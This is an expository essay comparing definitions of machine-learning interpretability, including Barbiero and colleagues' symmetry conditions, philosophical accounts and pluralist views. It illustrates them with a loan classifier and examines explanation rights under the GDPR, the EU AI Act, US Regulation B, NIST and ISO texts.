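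Computing time still matters, because a bank cannot give an applicant an explanation that it cannot compute. The 2025 paper on ensembles calls the ease of computing explanations "computational interpretability" and distinguishes it from the more common emphasis on human understanding. Understood in this sense, the complexity results can help the bank choose a type of model when it must guarantee that its explanations are correct. Experiments with people are needed to find out whether applicants understand those explanations.

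## Can one definition contain all the others?

People can call the loan classifier interpretable because it consists of rules, because they can predict its outputs, or because they can understand why it refused someone. The computer scientist Pietro Barbiero and his colleagues have tried to cover all of these reasons with one mathematical definition. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2025) proposed a definition in terms of prediction, and *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) added three more conditions. Barbiero and his colleagues argue that earlier definitions are not *actionable*, because a developer cannot use them to check whether a model is interpretable or to build one that is.

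They call their conditions *symmetries*. In mathematics, a symmetry is a change that leaves something else the same. For example, rotating a circle doesn't change its shape.

### Two routes to the same answer

The condition about prediction has the name *inference equivariance*. Models work with numbers and people with words, so it needs a translation between the two. Suppose that the bank codes a high income, a past default, a guarantor and long employment as 1 and their opposites as 0, and that an output of 0 means "refuse". For applicant A, the diagram is:

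| | Input | | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0, 1, 0, 1 | → run the model → | 0 |
| | ↓ translate | | ↓ translate |
| Loan officer | low income, past default, no guarantor, long employment | → predict → | refuse |

Two routes lead from the model's input to an answer in words. The loan officer can run the model and translate its output, or translate the input and work out the decision herself. The model satisfies the condition if both routes give the same answer for every input. If *m* is the model, *h* is the person's way of predicting and *τ* is the translation, then

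*τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every x*

Barbiero and colleagues call the model partially interpretable if this holds for only some inputs. They also accept that any function is interpretable in principle, because it needs only a suitable translation and someone who predicts in the right way.

Checking every input is easy for 16 applicants but not for pictures. A black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 pixels has 2^100 possible versions, or about 10^30, which is more than anyone could check. Both papers wrongly claim that this exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is roughly 10^80.

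### Compression, shared concepts and a familiar form

The other three conditions are meant to make the check practical and the translation trustworthy. *Information invariance* requires the model to compress its input, dropping irrelevant details but keeping everything that helps to determine the output. If *X* is the input, *Z* the compressed version and *Y* the output, then

*I(Y; Z) = I(Y; X)*

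where *I* measures how much one variable tells us about another. Dropping length of employment reduces the loan officer's 16 cases to 8. Replacing income and past default with the single concept "creditworthy" reduces them to 4.

*Concept-closure invariance* requires the translation to preserve meaning. Translating "black" as the French "noir" is sound because both words apply to the same objects, but translating it as "un" is not. The loan classifier's formula treats a high income and a clean record alike, so an officer who mixed up those two columns would still predict all 16 decisions correctly. But if the bank refused someone with a low income and a clean record, the officer would wrongly blame a past default.

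*Structural invariance* requires the model to have a form that its user can reason about. Barbiero and colleagues compare a student who understands only weighted sums with a researcher who also understands nonlinear functions. A model that outputs "yes" if exactly one of two conditions holds can be interpretable to the researcher but not to the student, because no set of weights reproduces it. Some fields also require a particular form. For example, a medical risk score may have to rise with each risk factor, in which case an unconstrained neural network fails the requirement, however accurate it is.

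### Two programs with the same outputs

Barbiero and colleagues claim that the prediction condition alone covers both Kim, Khanna and Koyejo's definition and Miller's. It covers most of the first definition, but Kim and colleagues also wanted people to predict *efficiently*, and the diagram doesn't limit how long the officer takes.

Miller's definition concerns causes, so it is harder to include. In the introduction to their 2025 paper, Barbiero and colleagues attribute Kim and colleagues' definition to Miller as well, but in an appendix they quote his own and argue for including it. They point out that an output has a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that, once known, make all others irrelevant for predicting it. In their models this set contains all the direct causes of the output and nothing else, so they conclude that a person who can predict the output from it understands how the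 causes lead to the decision.

For the loan classifier, the blanket is income, past default and guarantor. It is the same for all 16 applicants, so it does not identify the cause of A's refusal. However, an officer who can predict every case can work out the cause by asking what the classifier would decide if A had a guarantor or a higher income. So the claim is nearly right if Miller's causes are facts about the applicant.

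The prediction condition does not capture causes inside the program. Suppose one bank's program works out whether an applicant is creditworthy, then approves anyone who is creditworthy or has a guarantor. Another bank's program reaches the same decisions by looking up the answer in a table of all 16 possible applicants. An officer who knows the formula can predict both programs perfectly, using the same translation and reasoning, so both meet the condition equally well even though they compute their answers differently.

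But the programs refuse A for different internal reasons. If a programmer stops the first one halfway through A's application and changes "not creditworthy" to "creditworthy", it approves A. The second never computes creditworthiness, and refuses A because one row of its table contains "refuse". Deleting the guarantor rule from the first program would change six decisions, while changing A's row in the second would change only one. A programmer who has to correct a mistake needs to know about these differences, although A does not.

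The prediction condition can also be too strict. The applicant whose bank compares incomes with the average of 10,000 customers knew why the model refused the application, but could not have predicted the decision. Barbiero and colleagues could call that model partially interpretable. But that gives the whole model a low score, while Miller's question was about one decision.

### Can the other conditions close the gap?

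Barbiero and colleagues (2026) describe a user's ability to predict the output as "essential (but not enough)", partly because correct predictions do not show that users understand the model's internal behaviour. This fits badly with their claim that the prediction condition covers Miller's definition, but the other three conditions may supply what is missing.

Compression might rule out the 16-row table because it includes employment, but an eight-row table without employment would pass. Shared concepts do not distinguish the two programs either, since both use the same features. Barbiero and colleagues describe structural invariance as concerning how the model computes outputs from inputs, but their mathematics represents a model by the probability of each output given the input, and these probabilities are identical for the two programs. So none of the four conditions seems to distinguish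 the rules from the eight-row table.

The 2025 paper gives a better answer in an appendix on *functional transparency*, which requires users to understand the model's parameters as well as its concepts, so that they can predict the effect of changing a parameter. This requirement separates the two programs, because an officer who thinks the table follows rules would wrongly expect a change to A's answer to affect similar applicants too. The test resembles the interventions that researchers use to look for causal abstractions, which Barbiero and colleagues name as an inspiration. But it is not one of the four conditions, and nobody could apply it in full to a network with billions of parameters.

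The conditions also don't require the concepts themselves to be explained. A neural network might compute whether an applicant is "creditworthy" from 500 facts about their spending. If the loan officer agrees with its classifications and can follow the step from "creditworthy" to "approve", the four conditions seem to be met, but an applicant whom the network classifies as uncreditworthy would still not know why.

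### The Standard Interpretable Model

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, turned the approach into a method for building models. They start from assumptions about the user, derive symmetries from them, and convert each symmetry into a quantity that is zero when the model satisfies it. Their main example is a user with a fixed vocabulary of concepts and limited time. For this user there are three conditions instead of four:

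| Condition | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| aligned concepts | a change that increases a concept for the person must increase it for the model | enlarging an apple must raise the model's score for "size" |
| output depends on concepts | a change that affects no concept must not affect the output | turning the apple upside down must not change the label "apple" |
| tractable form | the model must combine concepts in a way the person can follow | for someone who reasons linearly, the output at *c* must be the average of the outputs at *c + δ* and *c − δ* |

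A straight line passes the test in the last row. The curve *c²* fails because the average of *(c + δ)²* and *(c − δ)²* is *c² + δ²*, not *c²*. Prediction no longer has its own condition, because the authors expect a model's form to make simulating it possible.

Developers can use these quantities as penalties during training, which makes the model satisfy the conditions approximately, or build the conditions into its architecture, which guarantees them for every input. Researchers can also use the quantities to measure existing models. The score for whether the output depends on concepts runs from 0 (satisfied) to 1 (completely violated). Barbiero and colleagues tested the language model Qwen2.5, treating the step-by-step reasoning it wrote alongside its answers as its concepts. It scored above 0.8, which suggests that the answers depended little on the written reasoning. Steerling-8B, a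 language model designed around about 33,000 labelled concepts, scored below 0.1 when they counted only the roughly 500 most active. Even 500 is too many for a person to inspect, but restricting the model to 16 made its predictions worse.

The paper's boldest claim is that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design". To test this, the researchers trained small language models on simple stories with 623 concepts. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text badly, and found that a model that could use only the concepts had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary one. They then added a *residual*, a second component that may use any information, and trained it so that it could not influence the component that uses concepts. This closed most of the gap, but when they switched the residual off, perplexity returned to about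 the level of the concept-only model. Good predictions therefore still depended on a component that users cannot read. The experiment shows that a readable component and an opaque one can usefully work together in the same model, but the trade-off remains for anyone who needs to understand the whole output.

Barbiero and colleagues also argue that once the assumptions about the user are fixed, a model can be checked against them by calculation, without a user study. The result then depends heavily on those assumptions. The eight-feature model of apartment prices would pass all three conditions for a user who can reason about linear models, although seeing its weights made people worse at predicting its output. A limit on the number of features could be added, but only an experiment with people could determine that limit.

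### A defence of feature attribution

The conditions exclude many popular methods. Barbiero and colleagues reject LIME and SHAP because these methods work with the original input and do not guarantee a compressed version that keeps all the relevant information. They also reject decision trees that split on individual pixels, because pixels are not shared concepts, and sparse autoencoders, because the network may combine the features they find in any way. The *Standard Interpretable Model* paper is stricter. In its comparison of methods, LIME, SHAP, ordinary decision trees and logistic regression meet none of the three conditions.

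According to Barbiero and colleagues, LIME and SHAP fail because they merely assume that their inputs are concepts people share, which is rarely true in practice. A defender of these methods could point out that it is true of the loan classifier, whose inputs are income, defaults and guarantors, and of much of the data that banks and hospitals keep in tables. The paper derives the other two failures from the first, so a small decision tree on the bank's data should avoid all three. For images, LIME can use patches of similar pixels instead of single pixels, though a patch may not match any concept a person has.

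The defender could also say that the comparison rests on a misunderstanding of what attribution is for. LIME is meant to explain single decisions, not to make a whole model interpretable. The same paper concedes in an appendix that users can control a model locally, near one input, using a simple model like LIME's. This would count as partial interpretability on the 2025 paper's scale.

Barbiero and colleagues make the good point in reply that an imitating model adds a second diagram. The imitation must agree with the original model, and the person's predictions must agree with the imitation's. If each pair agrees on 90% of inputs, the person may predict the original correctly on as few as 80%. This is a reason to report both rates of agreement, but not to define interpretability so that it excludes attribution, because a person who works directly with an opaque model may do even worse.

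### Interpretation as a change to an explanation

In *What is Interpretability?* (2020), the philosophers Adrian Erasmus and Tyler Brunet and the researcher Eyal Fisher define interpretation as something one does to an explanation to produce another that is easier to understand. They define interpretability as the ability to provide such an interpretation, rather than as a property of models.

"What Is Interpretability?" argues that neural networks are already explainable. It uses the example of a network that grades the density of breast tissue in mammograms. Someone can deduce the network's output from its weights, the pixel values and the law that it chooses the most probable grade, as Hempel and Oppenheim required of an explanation. A larger network requires a longer deduction, which is harder to understand but still explains the output.

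An interpretation can simplify an explanation by covering fewer outputs. Suppose a network has learned to remove the minus sign from any number it receives. For positive numbers, one can replace the full explanation with *f(x) = x*. Erasmus and colleagues call this simpler explanation local *relative to* the full one, because it explains a subset of the same outputs. This avoids having to decide whether an explanation is local or global in itself. An interpretation can also replace the model in the explanation with an approximation, or with an exact equivalent in a more familiar form.

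The two loan programs illustrate the last type. A bank can interpret the table of 16 answers by stating the two approval rules, which produce the same outputs. But a person who understands the rules may not understand the table, just as someone may understand an English sentence but not its equivalent in another language. Erasmus and colleagues conclude that understanding one thing does not automatically mean understanding its equivalent. A definition that depends only on a model's inputs and outputs will not capture this difference in understanding.

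The best argument for the account by Erasmus and colleagues is that it makes sense of the printout of ResNet's parameters, which counts as an explanation but still needs an interpretation. Under this account, hospitals can also keep an accurate but complex network and work on better explanations of it. Its weakness is that it doesn't define "understandable". Erasmus and colleagues acknowledge this and consider it a matter for psychology. They could reply that experiments can fill the gap by comparing how well people understand an output before and after the interpretation. But the experiments must also test whether the new explanation is still true of the model. For example, decision trees that imitate useful networks tend to be very large, and limiting their size makes them less accurate.

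### Accuracy, fidelity and relevance

In 2019, W. James Murdoch and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging interpretations: how accurately the model predicts, how faithfully the interpretation describes what the model has learned, and how relevant it is to a particular audience. These criteria are useful because they show where an interpretation goes wrong. The asthma rule, for example, came from an accurate model and faithfully described what the model had learned, but it was not relevant to doctors deciding whom to send home.

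Barbiero and colleagues say the prediction condition covers several researchers' definitions, including Murdoch's. That seems wrong, because a person could predict every output of a model and still learn nothing relevant to their question. The framework could include relevance among its assumptions about the user, but that assumption would have to come from outside the framework.

The objection to the three criteria is that "relevant" may be as vague as "understandable", and that nobody has said how much fidelity a bank may give up for a more relevant explanation. Murdoch could reply that the bank should decide this case by case. People could then use the criteria to compare explanations, but not to determine whether a given model is interpretable.

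### Doing without the concept

The philosopher Maya Krishnan doubts that researchers need a definition. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), she argues that "interpretability" and related words have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms, which makes them hard to use for solving the problems that made people want interpretable models. As Erasmus and colleagues summarise her view, looking for definitions also encourages people to treat transparency as the only solution to those problems, when there are others.

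Her argument is convincing when the underlying problem is clear. A bank worried about discrimination can compare approval rates and errors between groups, and may learn more from this than from reading the model, as Leblanc's example of the deleted sensitive feature showed. Grote takes a similar approach to medicine in *The Allure of Simplicity*, treating opacity as a problem only if it threatens a purpose, such as making sure that a model works on new patients or helping clinicians make good decisions with it. As an alternative to explanation, Grote considers *reliabilism*, roughly the view that a record of reliable results can justify trust in a model nobody understands.

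Erasmus and colleagues reply that having other solutions is not a reason to give up defining interpretability, especially while people confuse it with explanation and understanding. A record of good results also leaves some problems unsolved. The pneumonia models' good results on past patients did not show that the asthma rule was dangerous. Applicant A wants to know why the bank refused the loan, and statistics on its fairness and accuracy would not show why. Krishnan could answer that A should ask for the cause of the refusal, without using the word "interpretability". That would be enough for A, but researchers who want to compare ways of answering such questions still need a term for what they are comparing.

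### A separate definition for each purpose

If people want different things from interpretable models, perhaps each purpose needs its own definition. In physics, Gambhir and colleagues distinguish insight into a model's structure from the ability to connect the model with scientific knowledge, and they find that different tasks need different amounts of each. Physicists who use a model as a fast substitute for a slow simulation can tolerate an opaque structure as long as they know from physics where the substitute is valid. A workflow that other scientists have to reproduce needs a clear structure, whether or not its results are scientifically correct. A discovery needs both kinds of understanding, because scientists have to check the result and then relate it to what they already know.

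This is a strong argument for pluralism, because no single score could rank these models for all three tasks. Kevin Murphy goes further in his 2023 machine learning textbook, saying there will never be a universal mathematical definition. Barbiero and colleagues reply that such views have left researchers with long lists of desirable properties and no principle connecting them. If every group chooses its own definition, it can choose one that its own method satisfies. Barbiero and colleagues add that their conditions already refer to a particular person, so a mathematical definition can be universal and still give different results for different users.

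The *Standard Interpretable Model* paper concedes more to the pluralists. Barbiero and colleagues call their method a template and say that different assumptions about the user lead to different theories of interpretability, much as different postulates lead to different geometries. They also leave open whether their three conditions are complete. For the loan classifier, the bank would have to fill in the template at least three times: for A, who needs to know which changes would reverse one decision; for a loan officer, who has to predict new decisions in a few minutes; and for a programmer, who has to know what happens when a rule or a stored answer changes. The rule program could pass all three tests. The lookup table could pass the first two, with the approval rules as an explanation, but would fail the third if the programmer believed that the table worked by applying those rules.

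## Which definition do laws and technical standards use?

The law may determine what a bank has to tell applicant A, whichever definition of interpretability the bank chooses. Two EU laws give people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that involve automated systems, and American lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit. These provisions do not use the word "interpretable", but they do specify what a person is entitled to know, which may be a rule, a cause or something less definite.

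### A refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman called CK in court papers, because an automated assessment had found that she was not creditworthy. CK wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the credit rating firm that made the assessment, had reached this result. She relied on Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, at least when a machine alone makes the decision and it affects them significantly.

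The firm told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and claimed that anything more was a trade secret. In 2019 an Austrian court found that she could not understand her score from this. The information she received even suggested that her credit was very good. The firm disclosed nothing more, and when CK tried to enforce the judgment, a court in Vienna asked an expert what the firm would have to provide. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the firm had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The firm would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the information it gave her.

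The Vienna court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice ruled that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system works and of its result. The firm had to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data concisely and intelligibly, even if the calculation was complex.

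The Court did not adopt the expert's list. It held that a complex mathematical formula is not enough by itself, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. Gilpin and colleagues had made a similar point about printing out all of a network's parameters. The Court said that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017, but the Court did not require them. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says only that such information "could in particular be appropriate".

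A firm that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court ruled that the GDPR does not allow an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

### What the bank would have to tell applicant A

Suppose that the bank's computer refuses A without any human involvement, so that the same right applies. The judgment does not settle which explanation the bank must give, but it makes some much safer than others:

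| What the bank tells A | Would it be enough? |
|---|---|
| Every parameter of its neural network | No, because A could not follow it |
| "Having a guarantor is the most important factor in our model" | No, because A would not learn what else the bank used, or how |
| "Your lack of a guarantor counted most against you, then your income and past default equally" | Doubtful, because A would not learn what would have changed the result |
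| "We refuse everyone with a past default and no guarantor" | Doubtful, because A would not learn that the bank also used income |
| "You would have got the loan with a guarantor" | Possibly, but A would not learn that the bank used income and defaults |
| The approval formula in plain words, with A's own data | Probably |

The third statement describes A's SHAP contributions in words. It is more informative than what CK received but has a similar weakness, because a statement about weights does not show how they led to a refusal.

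The Court objected to *complex* formulas, so it presumably would not object to one that fits in a sentence. The bank could add that A would have got the loan either with a guarantor or with both a higher income and a clean record. A would then have a rule and all the minimal changes that reverse the decision. Giving A both is easy for the loan classifier, but other models may have dozens of such changes for a single decision, and the Court did not explain how a lender should choose among them.

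The purpose of the right should affect this choice. The Court tied the explanation to a person's right to contest the decision, not to getting a better result next time. Suppose the bank has mixed up two files, and A actually has a high income and no past default. "You would have got the loan with a guarantor" is still true given the data the classifier received, but it gives A no reason to suspect a mistake. A can ask for the data separately, but may not think to. An explanation meant to help someone contest a decision should therefore mention every fact that counted against them, even if changing one of those facts would have reversed the decision.

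The words "actually applied" also matter, because rules extracted to imitate a bank's network describe a procedure that the bank did not use. The Court did not discuss post-hoc explanations, so a national court might accept a good imitation. But a lender with a black box would have a stronger case if it ran the model itself on altered data and reported the results.

### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

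The EU's AI Act creates another right, against the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system. Under *Article 86*, as published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in reaching the decision and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

The decision qualifies only if the deployer based it on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, other than one for critical infrastructure. It must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes in *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* that Annex III includes credit scoring, so the loan classifier would presumably count as a high-risk system.

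The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. If the bank's computer refuses A by itself, A would probably have to rely on the GDPR. Article 86 is more useful if a loan officer makes the decision after seeing the classifier's output, because it does not require the decision to be fully automatic. The research group AlgoSoc argues that the article's practical effect may be limited, partly because it overlaps with the GDPR. The European consumer organisation BEUC is more hopeful, and argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. That would bring Article 86 close to the Court's reading of the GDPR, but the article contains no such test.

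"Main elements" could mean the rule that A fell under, the causes of the refusal or a list of the facts that counted. The requirement to explain the system's role is clearer, but the research definitions don't cover that role. Someone might understand the loan classifier perfectly and still not know whether the loan officer was allowed to overrule it.

### When does Article 86 apply?

The Austrian Sozialministerium's manual *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025) gives the date as 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, has since amended the Act but did not change the wording of Article 86. It also kept 2 August 2026 as the date for provisions without a date of their own, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows. Article 86 is one of these provisions, so on a literal reading it already applies.

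However, the amendment postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Those sections contain the rule that classifies such systems as high-risk. Since Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, a bank could argue that the article does not apply to any system yet.

Another change probably makes this argument unnecessary for most banks. If a high-risk system was in use before the postponed date, the Act applies to its operators only if they significantly change its design on or after that date. This includes every system in use today. A therefore probably cannot use Article 86 against a private bank before 2 December 2027, and perhaps not afterwards if the bank keeps its old classifier. For high-risk systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

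The GDPR may also change. In August 2026, the European Parliament was still considering a separate proposal to amend it, according to *AI Act* (Kowalski, 2026).

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives credit applicants a right to reasons for a decision, whether or not a computer made it. The Act covers businesses as well as consumers, while the GDPR protects only natural persons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender must disclose "the principal reasons for denying an application" and "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Broniatowski (2021) quotes these requirements in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US standards agency NIST.

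The bank could meet this duty by telling A: "You have no guarantor, you have a past default and your income is low." This is attribution in Miller's sense. The list does not include the bank's rule, and A cannot tell from it which changes would be enough.

But the list would help A more than a single counterfactual if the bank had mixed up its files, because A would immediately notice two false statements. So the American reasons may work better for finding errors and the information the EU Court suggested may work better for planning another application, but a lender could easily provide both.

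The lender must choose which reasons are "principal", but the rule does not specify how. Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility would rank the missing guarantor first, while people, who tend to prefer abnormal causes, might choose the default. The requirement that the factors be the ones "actually considered" is stricter. It would rule out a model that reproduces the lender's decisions using other features. Rudin raised this difference in features as one objection to explained black boxes.

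### How the NIST report separates the two words

Broniatowski cites such laws as a reason to define "explainability" and "interpretability" more carefully. In the report (NIST IR 8367), an *explanation* describes the mechanism that produced an output, and an *interpretation* conveys what the output means for a person's purposes. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation might be that the software detected an irregular flow of fuel, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

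The distinction comes from *fuzzy-trace theory* in psychology. The theory holds that people store information both exactly and in a simpler form called the *gist*, and that they prefer to decide using the least precise version that still makes a meaningful distinction. For example, an expert who sees that a yes/no classifier is right 52.4% of the time may remember only that it is useless, since guessing gives 50%. The expert would recognise that one that is right 26.7% of the time is more useful, because reversing its answers gives 73.3%. A novice who remembers only the exact numbers might choose the 52.4% classifier.

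If the bank uses the single-neuron version of the loan classifier, the explanation for refusing A a loan is that A's score was 0 − 1 + 2 × 0 = −1, below the threshold of 1. The interpretation might be that the bank considers A too risky without someone to back the loan. Broniatowski thinks explanations suit developers who need to find faults, while interpretations suit users who know the subject but not machine learning.

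Broniatowski's definitions conflict with much of the research. Explanations, as Miller describes them, are short, contrastive and suited to the listener, so they are closer to what Broniatowski calls interpretations. Rudin calls a rule list interpretable because of its form, but Broniatowski would treat a description of how the rules produced an output as an explanation. Broniatowski also makes interpretability and explainability depend on the user, whereas Rudin uses the terms to describe types of model.

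An interpretation in this sense can also leave out the real cause of an output. In one of Broniatowski's examples, a model uses symptoms such as fever and cough to estimate that a patient has a 5–10% chance of a bacterial infection, and recommends against antibiotics. The interpretation is that antibiotics would almost certainly not help, might have side effects, and could harm others by promoting resistance. This helps a doctor, but side effects and resistance are not among the model's inputs, so they justify the recommendation without describing how the model reached it. A lender that gave A only this kind of reason would probably not satisfy the EU Court or Regulation B.

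### The ISO/IEC standards

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a standard for AI terminology, ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), in July 2022. Two months later, the technology industry association ITI (2022) adopted ISO's definition of explainability. Under that definition, an AI system is explainable if it can express "important factors influencing the AI system results" in a way that people can understand. The explanation is meant to answer "why?" without arguing that the decision was the best one, which resembles Miller's distinction between explanation and justification. ITI noted that people often use "interpretability" to mean the same thing, whereas the NIST report distinguishes the two terms.

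The definition is easy to meet because a list of factors is enough. It therefore covers SHAP contributions and American refusal letters, and it sets no standard for which factors are important. But it is stricter than Rudin's view in one way, because the system must *express* the factors. A program that applies the approval formula but prints only "refuse" might not qualify, although anyone who read its one line of code would understand it.

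A newer technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 6254 from September 2025, has both "explainability" and "interpretability" in its title. It describes methods for meeting the explainability objectives of different groups, including researchers, companies, policy makers and end users, which fits the view that different people need different explanations.

### Rules, causes and predictions in the legal texts

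The texts differ in both scope and content:

| Text | Scope | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as the Court reads it | one decision and the principles behind it | the procedure applied, possibly through the effects of different data |
| AI Act, Article 86 | one decision and the system's role in it | the main elements |
| Regulation B | one decision | the principal reasons |
| NIST IR 8367 | mostly one output | the mechanism (explanation) or the meaning (interpretation) |
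| ISO definition | the system's results | the important factors |

None of these laws and standards requires if-then rules, although a short rule may be the easiest way to describe the procedure a bank applied. They also don't require that a person be able to predict the system's other outputs. The legal rights are mainly about single decisions. They come closest to Miller's definition because they are meant to help people understand why a particular decision went against them.

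The laws also don't specify how to check that a person has understood. A judge can read the bank's letter and decide whether it seems clear, but the bank could get better evidence by testing the letter on a sample of customers, using the kind of questions Walton proposed.
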